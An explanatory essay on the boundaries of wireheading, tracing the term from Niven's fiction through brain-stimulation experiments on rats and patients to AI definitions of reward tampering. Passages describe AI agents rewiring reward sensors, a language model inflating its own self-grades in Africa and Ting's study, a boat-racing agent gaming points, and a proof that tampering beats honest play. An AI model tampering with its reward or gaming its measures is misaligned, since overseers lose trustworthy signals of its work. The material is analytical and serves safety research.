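# When Does a Technology That Satisfies Preferences Count as Wireheading?

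## What wireheading means and why its boundary is disputed

Wireheading, in its core sense, means raising a reward or satisfaction signal directly instead of achieving what the signal is meant to track. The original case is an electrode that stimulates the brain's reward circuits. AI researchers also use the word for a machine that takes control of its own reward, and people use it more loosely for drugs, some kinds of entertainment and AI companions, which are AI systems that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. People who use the word disagree about where it stops applying.

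Suppose three people who were lonely all week feel less lonely tonight, all by the same amount, and would give the same answers on a questionnaire. Anna has switched on an electrode in her brain, a hypothetical device that relieves the feeling of loneliness. Ben has spent the evening talking to a chatbot that remembers what he told it on Monday. Carla has had dinner with an old friend. Most people would probably say that Carla got what she was missing, and that Anna got only the feeling that usually comes with it. Ben is harder to place because he had a conversation, which an electrode does not provide, but not with another person.

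### From a Niven story to machine learning

The word comes from science fiction and is usually credited to the American writer Larry Niven. His novella "The Organleggers" appeared in the magazine *Galaxy* in January 1969 and, as SF Encyclopedia's *Organlegging* records, was retitled "Death by Ecstasy" in a collection the same year. Early in *Death by Ecstasy*, the police show the narrator the body of a friend, emaciated and grinning in an armchair, with a cord running from a small black cylinder on top of his head to the wall socket. The narrator identifies the cylinder as a droud, "a current addict's transformer". Niven's later fiction uses "current addict" and "wirehead" for the same character. The stories had a basis in real experiments of the 1950s, in which rats pressed a lever to send current into their own brains. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, also gives science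 fiction as the probable source in its entry *wirehead*, although programmers use the word for a hardware enthusiast or an expert in local networks.

Writers on artificial intelligence took up the idea in the 2000s. Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all self-improving AI systems would come to protect their "utility measurement systems from corruption", where utility is the number a system uses to rank outcomes. By 2017, the standard AI definition was that an agent wireheads when it takes direct control of its reward signal or its sensors. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of theoretical learning agents, included a small grid with one tile that let an agent alter its own sensors so that every reward read as the largest safe whole number in JavaScript, about 10<sup>16</sup>. Walking to that tile is rational for an agent that only maximises reward.

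When the term wireheading moved into AI, it stopped implying pleasure. Niven's addict feels intense pleasure while starving, but we need not assume that the agent on the grid feels anything. For this reason, AI definitions refer to signals, measurements and goals, and applying them to people takes some care.

### Signals, proxies and wants

A reward signal is the internal quantity, in a brain or a machine, that reinforces behaviour or registers success. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, built one that works like an appetite. A simulated agent in a small grid of rooms has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that can grow with time and falls when the agent does the relevant thing. The agent's drive is the sum of the squares of these numbers, and its reward at each step is the amount by which the drive fell. Metoyer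 then gave the agent a button that sets all three needs to zero. Each need starts an episode at 0.5, so the drive starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, and pressing the button at the outset gives the agent a reward of 0.75 without its seeing a new view, picking anything up or opening a door. Anna's electrode relieves her loneliness in much the same way.

Relieving the three needs was meant to help the agent with a task, such as fetching a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal square. Relief was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal, as exam marks are for learning. A proxy can rise without any progress toward the goal. A measurement channel is the narrow part of a system that indicates whether the goal has been reached, such as a barometer, a score counter or a feeling of loneliness. A feeling of loneliness roughly indicates the state of a person's relationships but is very small compared with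 them.

The human case is more complicated because getting what one wants and feeling that one has got it are different events. Suppose a father wants his daughter's flight to land safely. The plane lands at nine, but her phone is dead and he hears nothing until eleven. He has want-fulfilment from nine, because what he wanted has happened, whether or not he notices. He gets felt satisfaction, the feeling that his want has been met, two hours later. Now suppose that the airline's app wrongly shows the flight as landed while the plane is still circling. He relaxes and goes to bed. He has felt satisfaction without want-fulfilment, and if he could see the whole situation he would not call himself satisfied.

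In ordinary goal-directed satisfaction, a person acts on the world, the wanted thing comes about, and the feeling of satisfaction follows because it came about. Carla, for example, wanted her friend's company, arranged dinner, and felt better because they spent the evening together. Pleasure in the result does not make an act wireheading. Neither does the fact that her brain's reward circuits were active throughout, since they are active whenever anyone enjoys anything.

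An agent whose goals concern the outside world also has a reason to leave its own signals alone. The father, offered a pill that would make him certain that the plane had landed, would presumably refuse it and keep ringing the airline. Tomasik (2014) makes the general argument, but calls it speculative. Simple reinforcement learners optimise raw input, so a faked signal works as well as a real one. A more sophisticated agent, whose goals are defined by its beliefs about the external world, may see that faking the signal would be worse, judged by its current goals, and so decline. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, found an exception to a related claim by the AI researcher Bill Hibbard, who held that an agent is safe from wireheading if its utility depends on the state of its model of the world. Some utility functions of this kind directly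 assign high utility to self-delusion. The human counterpart is a person who wants only to stop feeling lonely. Her goal concerns her own inner state, so it gives her no reason to refuse Anna's electrode.

### Four definitions

AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, gives the narrowest of the four definitions in common use. It defines wireheading as stimulating an agent's reward mechanism directly instead of achieving the agent's goals in the world. The site compares this to reaching into the agent's head and pushing up a counter that determines how satisfied it is. Under this direct-stimulation definition, Anna is a wirehead, but Carla and Ben are not. Ben's chatbot reaches him in the ordinary way, through his eyes and his understanding of language. The definition is fairly easy to apply once one knows where the reward mechanism is. Its weakness is that, on a strict reading,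 it excludes an agent that leaves the mechanism alone but feeds it false reports.

A much wider definition, also used in online discussion of AI, distinguishes an agent's true utility, calculated with respect to reality, from a substitute utility, calculated with respect to the agent's model of reality. The agent uses the substitute because the true utility is too hard to compute. An agent is wireheaded if it systematically exploits some discrepancy between the two, and it wireheads itself if it deliberately creates or looks for such discrepancies. "Systematically" excludes the father who trusts a faulty app once. The definition covers the electrode, heroin and the experience machine, the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary device for supplying any experience one likes. Whether it covers Ben depends on his true utility. If that includes being cared for by somebody, and his evenings with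 the chatbot register as though somebody cared, he is exploiting a discrepancy every night. This holds even if he has no false beliefs about software, provided that his feelings respond as they would to a friend.

Stuart Armstrong, in *Defining AI wireheading*, looked for a definition between these two. In his definition, there is a goal G, which may be implicit, and an agent wireheads when, "instead of moving towards G", it manipulates a narrow channel meant to measure G, after which the channel no longer measures G. Armstrong does not fix in advance what the channel is. Whoever applies the definition has to look at the whole set-up and judge whether some part of it can usefully count as a narrow measurement channel. This makes the definition flexible, but it also means that two careful people can disagree about the same case.

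The fourth account classifies cases more than it defines wireheading. In *The Wirehead Problem*, Tyler described wireheads as agents that have short-circuited their reward systems. One of his examples is a machine that has the goal of finding prime numbers and writes higher values into the counter that records how many it has found. Another is a machine that has the goal of cooling the planet and dips its thermometers in liquid nitrogen. In a 2011 essay he grouped such cases under the term "utility counterfeiting" and divided them into two types. In the wirehead problem proper, the agent gets its utility directly, as the prime-counting machine does. In the "pornography problem", the agent gets its utility by manipulating its sensory inputs, as the machine with the chilled thermometers would. The second type also includes the experience machine and the delusion box, a thought experiment in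 which an AI puts a distorting device between itself and the world.

The name is unfortunate, but the split is useful here because it puts Ben in a different category from Anna. Anna takes the reward directly, while Ben gets his satisfaction from sentences of the kind a friend would send. When somebody proposed "self-delusion" as a politer label, Tyler objected that a delusion is a belief held with conviction despite the evidence, and that people who look at pornography hold no such belief. Many chatbot users also know what they are talking to, and faked input can still satisfy them.

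Metoyer's button shows how fine the line between the two halves can be. Pressing it changes the need levels that the reward function uses but not the function itself, so Metoyer classes it as tampering with the function's input. Yet the needs are inside the agent, and in ordinary speech an agent that sets its own hunger to zero has given itself the reward. Tyler's split is clear when "inside" and "outside" are clearly distinct, but feelings such as hunger and loneliness are internal states that also carry information about the outside world.

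### Barometers, domes and carbon dioxide

Armstrong tested intuitions about wireheading on a weather-controlling AI that is rewarded for increasing air pressure. The AI could cheat by rewriting its internal reward counter, interfering with the wire that feeds the counter, or threatening the people who decide what goes on the wire. It could also take over all the world's barometers and set them to read high, or build a small dome around each barometer and pump in extra air. Armstrong judged all of these to be clear cases of wireheading. He then considered an AI that fills the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide. The result would be dreadful for the people who wanted pleasant high-pressure weather, but the AI would have raised the pressure everywhere, not merely manipulated a measurement. Armstrong judged this to be a failure of alignment and probably not wireheading.

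| What the AI does | Direct stimulation | Utility gap | Measurement channel | Tyler's split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites its reward counter | yes | yes | yes | takes the reward directly |
| Sets all barometers to read high | no | yes | yes | fakes the input |
| Builds domes over the barometers | no | yes | yes | fakes the input |
| Fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide | no | yes, if its model leaves out what the air is made of | no | neither |

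Armstrong gives the measurement-channel verdicts and the qualified "yes" for carbon dioxide. The other verdicts follow from the wording of the definitions, and a reader who interprets "directly" loosely might change one or two of the "no" verdicts in the second column.

In the dome case, nobody has tampered with the barometers, and each one correctly reports the pressure of the air around it. But that air is no longer connected to the weather, so the channel fails to measure the goal even though no instrument is faulty. The direct-stimulation definition does not cover this case, because the AI's reward mechanism is running exactly as its builders designed it.

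The domes differ from the carbon dioxide in size. They enclose a few cubic metres of air around each instrument, which is tiny beside the atmosphere, whereas the carbon dioxide is a change on the same scale as the goal. Armstrong accepted that this makes the boundary a matter of degree. If the domes grew and merged until one covered the planet, that would no longer be wireheading, and some cases in between have no clear answer. A commenter under the post disputed the example, arguing that no reasonably simple goal would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes, so the unclear cases would never arise in practice. That may well be right about optimising machines with simple goals, but it helps little with the human cases, where the technologies people build and sell are of middling size.

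### The objection to the wide definition

Armstrong objects that the utility-gap definition is "too general", almost as general as treating every Goodhart curse as wireheading. A Goodhart curse, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, occurs when somebody optimises a proxy so hard that it stops tracking the goal. Every case of wireheading is a Goodhart curse, since the wirehead maximises a stand-in for the intended objective, but the converse is false. Suppose the AI's model of the world represents pressure but leaves out the composition of the air. The carbon dioxide plan then scores perfectly in the model and terribly in reality. The AI is exploiting a gap between substitute and true utility, which the utility-gap definition counts as wireheading. But the same reasoning applies to any plan that goes wrong because a model left something out, provided the agent follows the plan systematically,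 and nearly every proxy failure fits that description.

A school that teaches to the test is optimising a proxy, and its pupils may end up with a narrower education than anybody wanted. But teachers use drilling and memorisation anyway, and the pupils do learn what the exam covers. Armstrong argued that, except in extreme cases, such a school has not gained control of a narrow measurement channel. A school would gain that control if it altered the marks after the exam.

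Armstrong was less sure whether wireheading had occurred in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an AI player learned to circle endlessly, hitting the same targets for points, and never finished the course. The score no longer reflected the purpose of the race. But steering and hitting targets make up most of the game, so the score is not a very narrow measure of it. Armstrong would be more willing to call it wireheading if an agent found a similar trick in SimCity, where the score reflects taxes, population, amenities and the rest of a working city. Metoyer draws a comparable line, using "wireheading" only for the agent that presses the button. An agent that repeatedly drops a key and picks it up, because each pick-up relieves a need, is "farming", which means gaming a reward cycle in the world.

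Another commenter under Armstrong's post asked why wireheading should be separated from other ways of gaming a reward if the remedies are the same. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) gives the best answer, which is that the remedies differ. The paper treats wireheading as a kind of reward hacking, which is any way of obtaining high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. In ordinary reward hacking, the reward function measures what its designers built it to measure, but they chose badly, so the remedy is a better specification. In wireheading, the agent interferes with the measurement and would do the same under a better specification, so the remedy is to build the system so that the agent cannot reach the reward channel. Tom Everitt, one of the two who examined Hibbard's claim, drew a similar distinction in a reply to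 Armstrong but preferred not to use the word "wireheading". He divides reward hacking into reward gaming, where the agent exploits a flaw in the process that computes its reward, and reward tampering, where it modifies that process. In his terms, Armstrong's wireheading is tampering with goal measurement.

Armstrong's definition seems too strong in saying that the agent manipulates the channel "instead of" moving towards the goal, because an agent can do both. Africa and Ting rewarded language models with the grades the models gave their own work. One of them, Mistral-7B, inflated its grades on arithmetic but kept its accuracy at about 0.75. Metoyer calculated that, in the settings he checked, the best strategy with the needs-resetting button is to press it once or twice and then finish the task, though the agents he trained mostly failed to find that strategy. Ben might likewise talk to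 the chatbot on Tuesday and ring his sister on Wednesday. If "wireheading" applies to him, it applies primarily to particular acts, and we would have to observe whether those acts crowd out the others.

### Whose goal counts as the true one

Any definition of wireheading that compares a signal with a goal requires someone to specify the goal. Armstrong made this point by saying that wireheading is "in the eye of the beholder". Suppose two AIs are competing for the highest score in a game, and their owners do not care how they get it. Then the score is the goal, and an AI that seizes the score counter has done what its owners wanted. If the owners had wanted the AIs to earn the score by playing the game, the same act would be wireheading.

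A machine's designer can usually say what its reward signal is for, but a human feeling such as loneliness has no designer. Its purpose could be defined in at least two other ways. One is to look to natural selection, which shaped human drives, and treat survival and reproduction as their true purpose. Diet drinks and sex with contraception would then count as wireheading, and the term would cover too much of ordinary life to be useful. People also have no obvious reason to care what natural selection favored. The person's own goals are a better standard. Somebody who enjoys sexual pleasure for its own sake gets some of what he wants from pornography, even if he would rather have a partner, and on this view nothing about the pleasure is counterfeit.

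But if the person's own goals are the standard, Anna's case is less clearly wireheading too. AISafety.info concedes in a footnote that some pure hedonists would argue that only pleasure and pain matter. If Anna is one of them and wants only the feeling, then the feeling is G. The electrode produces it, the feeling is an accurate measure of whether she has it, and by Armstrong's test she has not wireheaded. Even the plainest example in the literature depends on an assumption about what the person wanted, which is normally so safe that nobody states it.

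Africa and Ting's formula shows exactly where the assumption enters. An agent takes an action *a*, the world moves to a state *s′*, and the agent receives an observation *o*, on which its reward depends. An action is task-focused if it affects the observation only through the state, so that the probability of *o* given *s′* does not depend on *a*, or *O*(*o* | *s′*, *a*) = *O*(*o* | *s′*). Wireheading is choosing an action that breaks this condition in order to exploit the observation. Whether an action breaks the condition depends on what *s′* includes. If the state is the pressure of the atmosphere at large, the domes change the reading without changing the state, so building them is wireheading. If the state includes the air immediately around each barometer, the domes change the state and the barometers measure it correctly, so building them is task-focused.

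Ben's evening has the same structure. If the relevant state is getting an attentive, detailed answer when he describes his week, the chatbot brings that state about, and his relief is an accurate report of it. If the state is another person knowing how his week went and caring about it, the conversation has changed the report but not the state. Which description is right depends on what Ben wanted when he sat down. He may have wanted some of each, and he may not have asked himself.

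## Electrodes in the brain's reward circuits

The electrode in Niven's stories was modeled on one used at McGill University in Montreal. In 1953 the psychologist James Olds was sending quarter-second bursts of current into the brain of a rat as it wandered around an open enclosure. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), Olds noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last burst. He and his colleague Peter Milner then put electrodes in nine brain regions across 15 rats, gave the rats a lever that switched on the current, and published the results in 1954.

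Olds and Milner scored each rat by the share of half-minute intervals in which it pressed the lever at least once. SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation* reports that the four rats with electrodes in the septal area, just above the hypothalamus, responded in 75 to 92% of intervals when the lever delivered current and in 6 to 21% when it did not. Two rats with electrodes in a relay for hearing never pressed the lever while it delivered current, presumably to avoid the stimulation, but did so in 21 to 31% of intervals after the current was turned off.

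Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, measured how fast rats pressed a pedal. Without current, a rat stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour because it lay in front of the only opening in the box. When pressing delivered current, the rate was about 200 an hour at some sites in the front of the brain, about 5,000 in the rear of the hypothalamus, and up to 7,000 at one site in the midbrain, which is nearly two presses a second.

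Maze experiments suggested that the lever pressing was more than a tic caused by confinement in a small box, a possibility Olds had considered. Rats that ran a maze for current took over 100 seconds on their first run. Three days later, they took 12 seconds on the first run of the day, before they had received any current that day. Other rats had to cross a grid that shocked their feet to reach the next lever. Well-fed rats running for brain stimulation put up with far more painful shocks than rats running for food after 24 hours without it.

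### Whether the rats starved

Popular accounts usually combine results from different experiments when they say that the rats pressed until they starved. The philosopher David Pearce (2026), in *Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering*, describes the standard image as a rat that presses 7,000 times an hour until it dies of self-neglect. When Olds left rats with the pedal for 48 hours, a typical one with a hypothalamic electrode pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then started again. Rats with electrodes further forward slowed down. A rat with an electrode in the septal area, the site that made the 1954 experiment famous, pressed 1,000 times in an hour if it had the pedal for only an hour a day, and about 1,000 times in total if it had the pedal all day.

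The evidence about food comes from experiments that made rats choose between it and brain stimulation. Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, gave 16 rats half an hour a day in a box with two levers, one for brain stimulation and one for water in the first round or food in the second. Outside that half-hour, the rats had no access to whichever of water or food was being tested. Eight of them almost entirely neglected both water and food over the four days of each test. The other eight kept eating and drinking at a steady rate. All eight rats that neglected food and water, and none of the others, had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract that runs through the hypothalamus, or in the area where its fibres converge.

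In earlier experiments, some rats that had access to food and current together for only a short time each day gave up food to the point of starvation. But a rat with free access to both need not starve. Valenstein and Beer (1964), in *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, gave one rat uninterrupted access to the current for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 presses a minute, about 840,000 in total, and was still pressing when the test ended. It must have stopped to drink, because no rat lives 20 days without water. The claim that rats starved to death is therefore fair only for certain electrode sites, and only when the rat has to eat or press in the same short period.

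Rossi and Stutz also tested why the rats ignored food. An earlier proposal was that the current made the animal feel fed. If so, the rat would resemble Metoyer's simulated agent, whose button sets its needs to zero. Rossi and Stutz recorded each rat's pattern of stimulation and played it back while only the food or water lever worked. The rats ate and drank about as much as before, so the current had not removed their hunger. Instead, they had preferred the current to food when they had to press for it.

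### Patients with electrodes

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, began implanting electrodes in psychiatric and epileptic patients in the 1950s, according to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*. In one session, a woman with a blank face and a tired monotone began to giggle when a technician she could not hear stimulated her septal area. HedWeb's *The Orgasmic Brain* reproduces the exchange, in which she could not say what she was laughing at but told Heath, "You must be hitting some goody place."

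Heath's best-known patient is B-19, a 24-year-old gay man with epilepsy and suicidal depression. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) describes how Heath stimulated B-19's brain in 1972 to see whether the man would have sex with a female prostitute. The episode is now infamous in the history of attempts to "convert" gay people. According to Gizmodo, when B-19 had the controls, he activated the electrode hundreds of times in three hours and did not want to be unhooked. Heath wrote that B-19 reported pleasure, alertness and warmth. But Heath had already found in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) that patients may stimulate themselves at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

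*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) reports the closest human parallel to the rat. A 48-year-old woman had an electrode in her right thalamus to relieve chronic pain, and she controlled the current herself. The stimulation also produced erotic sensations, which were stronger when she ran it at 75% of the maximum and added short bursts at full power, though the bursts never brought her to orgasm. According to the clinical description quoted by Mind Hacks, at her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed an ulcer on the fingertip she used to turn the dial. She continued through episodes of racing heartbeat and tampered with the device to get more current. At times she begged others to limit her access, but each time she soon demanded the stimulator back. By the end she had frequent anxiety attacks and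 was almost completely inactive.

Deep brain stimulation, in which an implanted battery powers an electrode in the brain, is now an established treatment for Parkinson's disease, and doctors also use it for some psychiatric disorders. One patient, a 33-year-old German man with obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety, had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, a central part of the reward system. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes how the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried different settings and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety from 1 to 10. At 1 volt his happiness was around 2 and his anxiety 8. At 2 volts they were 3 and 6. At 4 volts his happiness reached 10, his anxiety vanished, and he compared the feeling to being high on drugs. At 5 volts it was "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7. He and Synofzik agreed on 3 volts. The next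 day he said he felt fine but asked for a higher setting, because he needed to be a little happier in the weeks ahead. Synofzik refused, and the man stopped coming after a few check-ups.

A later ethics paper, *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins, 2012), found no convincing intrinsic objection to using stimulation to make even healthy people happier. Its objections were practical. Nobody had shown that stimulation would benefit healthy people, and it was expensive and could do severe harm. The psychiatrist Damiaan Denys took a harder line with a young woman whose compulsions had not improved but who suddenly felt very happy. When she asked to keep the settings, Denys told her that his job was to rid her of her complaints, and he switched the device off.

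To treat depression, the neurologist Helen Mayberg and the surgeon Andres Lozano targeted area 25, a small region of the cortex that is overactive in depressed patients. Their first patient, in 2003, felt nothing at the lowest contact on the electrode. At the next contact, half a millimetre higher, she reported a sudden great calm and compared it to seeing the first shoots of spring. The feeling vanished when they cut the current. Nautilus reports that the lasting benefit came gradually over months and had nothing to do with euphoria. Mayberg compared the treatment to lifting a foot off the brake and said she brought her patients "from minus 10 to 0". One patient with a past drinking problem went home and waited to feel intoxicated, and Mayberg had to explain that this would not happen.

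Mayberg warned that stimulating the reward system would produce people who demand more and more current. Thomas Schläpfer, a psychiatrist who did stimulate it, disagreed. His patients had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, the same tract where stimulation led Rossi and Stutz's rats to ignore food. Schläpfer said he had never seen even mild mania in these patients. Too much current gave them a tingling feeling, as if they had drunk too much coffee. One difference from the rats is that a clinician chose the patients' dose.

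### Wanting without liking

Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, has spent much of his career arguing that a rat pressing a lever 5,000 times an hour is not necessarily enjoying itself. He distinguishes wanting, the motivational pull of a thing, from liking, the pleasure it gives.

Researchers can measure liking and wanting separately in rats. As *On the physiology of jouissance* explains, they judge liking by the animal's facial reactions to a taste, some of which other species share, and wanting by how hard the animal will work to get it. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* reviews experiments that change the level of dopamine, a chemical messenger that people long thought was the brain's pleasure signal. Rats with more dopamine run more eagerly towards sweet food, eat more and work harder for it, and blocking dopamine has the opposite effect. Neither change reliably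 alters the facial reactions. In people too, raising dopamine is not enough to produce pleasure.

The brain seems to produce liking and wanting by different means. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge attributes liking to a network of small, easily disrupted "hedonic hotspots", and wanting to a large, robust system that includes the dopamine projections. Olds estimated that his electrodes excited cells at least half a millimetre from the tip in every direction, so they would probably hit the large system more often than the small one.

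Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, concluded that the classic "pleasure electrodes" may not have produced pleasure. If they are right, the standard example of pure pleasure is mostly an example of compulsion. The 1986 patient fits this reading well, since people do not usually beg others to take away something they simply enjoy. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reported a result that also fits, which is that every rat whose electrode made it eat would also work hard to switch the same electrode on. A stronger appetite would explain why the rats started eating, which a pleasant feeling of fullness would not.

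The conclusion is much less secure for some of the human cases. Heath's patient giggled, and the German patient gave his happiness the highest score on the scale. It would be odd to tell him he was mistaken. Nobody scored the facial reactions of Olds's rats at the pedal, so the claim that they felt little pleasure is an inference from later work. Pearce goes further and calls the rat "urgently miserable", but the evidence does not support this, because a lack of extra liking does not show misery.

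### Whether the subject gets what it prefers

If preference means whatever an animal chooses, the rats got what they preferred. In a 1959 experiment, rats could also control the current. They had two levers that both delivered stimulation, but each press of one raised the current slightly and each press of the other lowered it. Purdue University Fort Wayne's *Stein & Ray (1959) Figure 1* shows that two rats switched between the levers to keep the current within fairly narrow bounds, one for four hours and the other for six. Neither rat drove the current to its maximum, which an agent that only maximised reward would have done.

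But preference has another sense. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* describes how Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson distinguish ordinary wanting, which has a goal that a person can state, from the urge that dopamine systems produce in response to cues. The two usually agree, but in the 1986 patient they conflicted. She expressed the first when she asked for limits on her use of the stimulator, and the second when she demanded it back after a short separation. It is reasonable to give the request for limits more weight, because she made it while the stimulator was in reach and she could see the harm it was doing. Using it satisfied the urge, but she probably lost what she would have chosen for her life as a whole.

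The German patient's request is harder to dismiss. He made it calmly, gave a reason, and accepted the refusal. The stimulation was already running and may have influenced his request, but mood-altering medication could do the same to any patient's requests. If he was asking for what he really preferred, any argument for refusing him has to rest on risk, cost or the proper role of doctors.

This also narrows the exception for pure hedonists, which assumed that the electrode supplies the feeling they want. A hedonist with an electrode like the rat's might get an overwhelming urge to press but little pleasure, which would be a failure by her own standard.

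### Pearce's argument about mood

Pearce has argued since the 1990s that people should use biotechnology to abolish suffering. His opponents reply that this amounts to wireheading the species. He answers that he instead proposes raising the set-point, the level of mood to which a person tends to return after good or bad events. He expects this to be done eventually mainly by genetic means. In his view, ordinary life would feel better, but people would still think, love and pursue projects as before. He cites the depressed patients with electrodes in area 25, who resumed work and relationships when the treatment succeeded.

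An artificial agent can hack its reward because its designers used the reward as a proxy for their goal, which leaves a gap between the two that the agent can exploit. Pearce's more ambitious claim is that organisms have "no analogous gap", because nobody chose pleasure as a proxy for human flourishing. In his view, feelings of pleasure and pain are the organism's own evaluation of its state, so altering them changes the evaluation itself.

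Pearce is right about evolution, but a proxy can differ from its goal even without a designer, because people themselves want things other than feelings. The father misled by the airline's app would call his relief a mistake without needing anyone else to specify what he should want. A person's proxy can therefore fail by that person's own standards, so Pearce's contrast between humans and AI proves less than he wants it to.

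Pearce does have an answer to this. He accepts that flourishing involves achievement, relationships and knowledge as well as pleasant feelings, and says that his proposal would replace none of them. We do not say that curing malaria is wireheading on the grounds that health is only a proxy for a good life. This is the better argument, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose that mood on a given day is a baseline plus a response to the day's events:

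mood = *b* + *r*

Raising *b* by two points lifts good days and bad days equally, so the difference between them stays the same. Similarly, a thermometer that reads two degrees too high still shows whether a room is getting warmer. But the German patient at 4 volts was already at 10 on a ten-point scale, so good news could not have raised his score. Synofzik refused for much the same reason, telling him that a person should leave room for mood to rise and fall.

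A uniform lift in mood can still do harm, because some people act only when a feeling becomes bad enough. Someone who rings her sister when her loneliness reaches 7 out of 10 will ring less often if her loneliness is always two points lower, even though it still rises and falls with her circumstances. Pearce sees a version of this danger. He says that a genetic change that increased liking and eliminated wanting, leaving a contented creature with no motive to do anything, would be wireheading in the bad sense. Whether anyone could raise mood substantially without weakening motivation is an empirical question. Pearce points to people who are naturally cheerful and active, which shows that the combination is possible but not that an engineer could produce it.

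### Pain from damaged nerves

Pain normally warns of injury, and somebody who numbs a broken ankle and goes running will make it worse. Neuropathic pain, which comes from nerve damage, can persist with no injury left to protect. *Spontaneous neuronal hyperactivity in the medial and intralaminar thalamic nuclei* describes recordings from the thalamus of patients who had pain after losing nerve input from part of the body. In eight of them, the cells fired in spontaneous bursts so continuously that the researchers could not study how those cells responded to touch.

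The patient loses no information when such a signal is silenced, because it has stopped tracking anything. He also gets what he wants, which is relief from pain. Surgeons stimulated the thalamus for this purpose for more than two decades, although Duncan, Kupers and colleagues noted in *Stimulation of Human Thalamus for Pain Relief* (1998) that little was known about how it worked. The treatment has to be selective, because if it also dulled the pain of a fresh burn on the same hand, the patient would lose information about a new injury.

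The same test applies to Anna, whose loneliness presumably reflected something true about her week. If she had close friends, saw them often and still felt desperately lonely, switching the feeling off would look more like treatment.

### The four definitions applied

The table applies the definitions of wireheading to the main cases. Several verdicts depend on assumptions about what the subject wants.

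| Case | Direct stimulation | Utility gap | Measurement channel | Tyler's split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry rat presses for current instead of food | yes | yes | yes | takes the reward directly |
| The 1986 patient's erotic use of her stimulator | yes, on a loose reading | yes | yes | probably fakes the input |
| Accumbens stimulation at 4 volts | yes, if he wants more than the feeling | depends on what he wants | yes, if mood is meant to track his life | takes the reward directly |
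| Stimulation that relieves depression | no | no | no | neither |
| Stimulation that stops neuropathic pain | no | no | no | neither |

The rat counts as wireheading under all four definitions, though for a slightly different reason than usual. The current raises a reward signal in that it reinforces pressing, but it may not indicate success or give much pleasure. This strengthens the case under the utility-gap definition, because the rat's urge to press is stronger than the benefit warrants, whether its true utility is survival or enjoyment.

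The 1986 patient is a difficult case for any definition that relies on the electrode's location. Her electrode was inside the brain, but in a part of the thalamus that relays sensations from the body. The current may have imitated touch more than it triggered a reward, which would make her case more like that of the machine with chilled thermometers than that of the machine that rewrites its counter.

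Therapeutic stimulation uses the same hardware, but the direct-stimulation definition excludes it by requiring that stimulation happen "instead of achieving the agent's goals in the world". A depressed patient who goes back to work is achieving more of her goals than before. Armstrong's definition excludes pain relief because the pain channel had stopped measuring anything before surgery. Both exclusions depend on the original signal being faulty. If the depression were an accurate response to a terrible marriage, and the current only made the marriage bearable, the "no" in the measurement-channel column would have to change.

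## Artificial agents that take over their own reward

Artificial agents are easier to judge than patients with electrodes. Whether a patient was wireheading depended on what she wanted and what her mood was tracking, and no instrument measures either. The designers of an artificial agent can write down its goal, the signal used to measure it, and the ways the agent's actions can interfere with that signal. They can then work out what the agent will do.

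Everitt and Hutter's model in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* needs only one line of mathematics. The agent acts, and its action leaves the world in a state *s*. Whoever set the task values that state at *u*(*s*), the true reward. The agent never sees this number. It sees an observed reward *r*, which is the true reward after a distortion *d* has acted on it:

*r* = *d*(*u*(*s*))

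The distortion *d* is part of the state of the world, so the agent's actions can change it. Normally *d* leaves the number unchanged, so the two rewards are equal. If the agent rewires its reward sensor to always report 1, *d* turns every number into 1.

Their running example is a chess program that gets a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Suppose, to add some figures, that it wins 60% of its games and loses the rest, so honest play has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Suppose also that rewiring the sensor takes so long that the program loses on time.

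| Action | Expected true reward | Expected observed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Play the game | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Rewire the sensor | −1 | 1 |

An agent that maximises observed reward rewires the sensor, because it expects a reward of 1 from rewiring and 0.2 from playing chess. An agent that maximises true reward plays chess, even if it has the same beliefs about chess and sensors, because it expects a true reward of 0.2 from playing and −1 from rewiring. Being better at chess would not stop the first agent from rewiring the sensor. If it won 99% of its games and lost the rest, it would expect 0.98 from playing, which is still less than 1.

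Africa and Ting proved a general version for an agent whose largest possible reward is 1. If some distorting action always yields that reward, and no honest action has an expected reward above some smaller number *r*<sub>task</sub>, then distorting beats any honest action by at least 1 − *r*<sub>task</sub>, however heavily the agent discounts the future. In the chess example the margin is 0.8. The proof assumes that the distorting action is always available and carries no penalty, and the second assumption matters a good deal.

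### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would deceive themselves if they could. They imagined an agent that observes the world only through a box, which runs a program. At first the program changes nothing, but the agent can rewrite it to show whatever the agent likes.

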